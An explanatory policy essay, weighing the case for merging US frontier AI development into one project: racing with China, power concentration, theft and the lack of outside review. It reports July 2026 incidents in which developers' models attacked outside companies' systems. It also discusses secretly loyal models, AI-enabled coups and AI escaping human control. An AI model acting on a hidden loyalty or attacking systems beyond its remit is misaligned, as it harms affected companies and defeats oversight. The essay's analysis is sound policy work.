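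The effect of a merger on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. Faster development now could lengthen that lead and in principle allow more caution at the most dangerous stage. Davidson and Hadshar place that stage between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Suppose the leading American company is 24 months from human-level AI and the leading Chinese company is 32 months away. A merger gives one project all the American companies' chips and cuts the remaining time by a quarter, to 18 months. If China's pace doesn't change, the American lead grows from 8 months to 14, and the project can spend more than a year on safety before China catches up.

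If China responds by merging its own developers, it may also cut its remaining time by a quarter.

| | United States arrives | China arrives | Time available for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | Month 24 | Month 32 | 8 months |
| American merger only | Month 18 | Month 32 | 14 months |
| Both countries merge | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Both merge, but reorganisation costs the United States three months | Month 21 | Month 24 | 3 months |

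China's response removes the whole gain and two months of the original lead, because the same percentage saves more time for a country with further to go. A second country also has human-level AI eight months earlier than it would have without either merger.

But a single project may be able to use more of its lead than separate companies can. Without a merger, the leading American company couldn't spend all eight months on safety if another American company were only six weeks behind. A six-month lead held by a single project could therefore allow more safety work than an eight-month lead held by one of several rivals. A common rule for all American developers would also make the full eight months usable, so the case for a merger depends heavily on whether the government could regulate separate companies well.

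Davidson and Hadshar give reasons why the merger might not speed up the United States. A large project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer separate teams could mean fewer new ideas. China might try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan to cut off the project's chip supply. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it hard to defend a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

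China's reaction to an American merger is uncertain. Merging its own companies would not increase China's small share of the world's AI chips, so the American lead could grow if chips are China's main constraint. But Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American merger could provoke a race that would otherwise not happen.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to set out the usual argument for racing. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, provided that neither country's choice depends on the other's.

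That condition is doubtful. If China had a 10% chance of racing when the United States held back, and a 70% chance when the United States raced, holding back would be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the United States on average, and racing 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the example shows how provocation can reverse the argument, but not how likely that is. They also think racing creates far more danger than these payoffs reflect. A merger intended to make AI safer could also provoke China to race, because Chinese officials would see all the American chips going to one project and could not be sure of its purpose.

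The United States could try to lengthen its lead without merging its developers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations. They also want to avoid creating a regulator that could be used to concentrate power in a few companies.

### Power without rivals

Davidson and Hadshar think the main drawback of a merger is that it concentrates power. The project would have more resources than any one developer has now, and no Western competitor could match its AI.

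Rival developers can expose wrongdoing because they understand the technology and may gain from a competitor's embarrassment. Suppose someone inside a company secretly trains a model to serve the chief executive, even when that means breaking the law. Davidson and Hadshar call this a secret loyalty. Engineers at another company might discover it by testing the model, or recognise the signs because they had looked for the same problem in their own models. After a merger, most people with those skills would work for the project and depend on it for their careers.

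Competition also gives people outside the developers access to advanced AI. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to one that sells a similar model, so companies have a strong reason to release good products early and at low prices. A single project could keep its most capable systems for its own use. That could weaken oversight, because courts, journalists, businesses and foreign governments might need comparable AI to check what the project was doing.

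A single project would probably be closer to the government than several would be. The president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain access to state resources, and the government would gain access to the only frontier AI in the West. Each would become less able to act as an independent check on the other.

Merging development into one project could make it easier to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse. A person who controlled sufficiently capable AI might not need them. If several companies had similar systems, the coup's opponents could use one of them to detect or resist it. Whoever controlled a single merged project would face no comparable system in the West. Davidson and Hadshar worry that a small group could establish a permanent dictatorship. Even without a coup,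 fewer people would have a say in how society uses AI.

Having several companies doesn't guarantee protection against concentrated power. Their leaders could work together or support the same politician, and Ackerman thinks that power is already too concentrated in private hands. The downside of a merger is the concentration it adds, and it adds less if a few companies would dominate anyway.

### Whether checks would hold

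One way to limit a single project's power is to give it only part of the work. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the project could train the basic models and test their safety, while many private companies adapt those models and compete to sell them. The public would still have a choice of products, although all would depend on the same supplier.

The law could also forbid the project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies. It could limit the project's ties to the government and require the project to publish what its systems can do and how dangerous they are.

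Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such limits would last. A company with competitors has to keep serving customers to survive, whereas a monopoly shares its models because a policy requires it to, and it may become powerful enough to ignore the policy or get it changed. They had not seen a plan that seemed nearly robust enough, though they thought one might exist.

Shared ownership would make the project answer to more than one government. Suppose the United States held 60% of the votes in a coalition and important decisions needed 75%. It could block any such decision, but it would need partners with at least 15% of the votes to pass one. Forethought has examined voting rules for a coalition led by the United States. It used Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, as a model for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a scientific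 experiment. Votes would protect the coalition's members only if the country hosting the computers obeyed the results.

Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes a much more limited form of public ownership, in which governments take small stakes in AI companies through a separate fund with limited voting rights. Citizens would share the profits without officials controlling the companies. He warns that a government that is a shareholder, customer and regulator at the same time might protect its investment from safety rules. A single government project would make this conflict worse, because the government would both own and regulate the only developer.

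### Guarding one project or several

A thief who copies a model's parameters can use the model without training it. If China stole the project's best model, even a long American lead could disappear.

If each of three companies independently has a 10% chance per year of having its best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is 27%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same security. The single project would also have more money for defence and better access to government expertise.

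But the merged project's model would be a more valuable target. If that attracted enough additional effort to raise the project's risk of theft from 10% to 27%, the merger would not make theft any less likely than it was with three separate companies. The government could instead help the separate companies improve their security. If it cut each company's risk to 4%, the total for all three would be about 12%, close to the single project's original 10%. Thieves can also exploit people and buildings, and a very large project might have more of both than the companies it replaced.

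Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to prevent theft by criminals and small states than theft by China. Weaker thieves would be unable to steal from a harder target, but China has the resources to keep trying and would have an even stronger reason to do so.

Critics of their analysis doubt that the government could protect several companies equally well, since a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. Another objection, which favours separate companies, is that a merged project that develops AI faster will have a dangerous model sooner and less time to secure it. Comparing the two arrangements on the same date therefore makes the merger look too safe, and it is fairer to compare them at the same level of capability.

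An adversary might also try to destroy the project. Karl Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), considers attacks ranging from sabotage and assassination to military strikes. He emphasises that a country could attack because it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, even if the belief was false. To reduce the risk, a government can protect its facilities, threaten retaliation or reassure the other side, for example by sharing technology. Putting the whole American effort into one project would make a successful attack more damaging and could increase the fear that motivates one.

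### Mistakes that nobody else notices

A merger reduces the number of projects whose mistakes could cause a disaster, but it also removes the other teams that might have noticed a mistake in time.

The incidents of July 2026 can be used to argue both for and against a merger. According to Daalder, Anthropic checked its logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found that its own models had attacked outside companies' systems. If there had been only one developer, no rival's disclosure would have prompted that search. But the two companies had made similar mistakes, and neither prevented the other's.

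The value of additional teams depends on how many of each other's mistakes they catch. Suppose that each developer has an independent 5% chance of making a mistake that would lead to a disaster. Three developers are then as safe as one only if other teams catch about two-thirds of these mistakes in time, which lowers each developer's chance of causing a disaster to about 1.7%. With six developers, the required share rises to about 83%. Rivals can rarely test each other's unreleased models, so they probably don't catch that many now.

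A single project could try to keep the benefit of independent review by giving a separate team the job of finding faults and the power to stop training. A coalition could put the teams in different countries. These teams would be less independent than competitors, since they would share an employer and perhaps a training method. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines what a project under direct US government control would need. The first priority it lists is to keep assessing how hard alignment is and whether the project is on track to solve it. An error in that assessment would be especially serious because there would be no competitor to offer a second opinion.

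### Whether a single project is coming anyway

Some supporters of a merger think that development will end up in one project whatever happens, and that governments should therefore design a good one early. Rising costs are one reason to expect this. Suppose it costs 50 billion dollars to train a frontier model and the whole market brings in 80 billion. One developer makes a profit, but two that split the market evenly take in 40 billion each and lose money. If the market brings in 120 billion, both can cover their costs. As Davidson and Hadshar argue, high costs therefore reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one.

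A more serious possibility is that AI will begin to improve itself so quickly that the leader leaves everyone else behind. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first project to build AGI could then become a world government in practice. If so, keeping several companies today would not keep power divided, and the important question would be who controls that project. The note concludes that this makes it more desirable for governments to lead the first project, and for a coalition of democracies to run it instead of a single country.

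Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could prevent such dominance. A government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell its competitors the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, competitors could always buy a model about a year behind the frontier. But the leader would still be extremely powerful, and a year could be a long time if AI were improving itself.

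### An uncertain balance

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether merging Western development would be good or bad. They think it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They expect China to speed up in response, and they think regulation and government help with security could give separate companies most of the benefits of a merger. They also believe that carrying out either arrangement well matters more than which one is chosen.

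The most important disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Davidson and Hadshar put the danger from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and acknowledge that they have not modelled the trade-off. Suppose that a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth but add two percentage points to the risk that someone permanently seizes power. The merger would then remove one point of takeover risk if that risk is 10%, and four points if it is 40%. Someone who regards the two outcomes as equally bad should therefore support the merger only if the risk of takeover is above 20%.

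This calculation assumes that the merger reduces the risk of takeover. Critics who expect a central bureaucracy to slow progress think the merger would reduce that risk substantially by giving safety research more time. But if the merger provokes a faster race with China, it could increase both risks, and a greater fear of takeover would then be a reason to oppose the merger.
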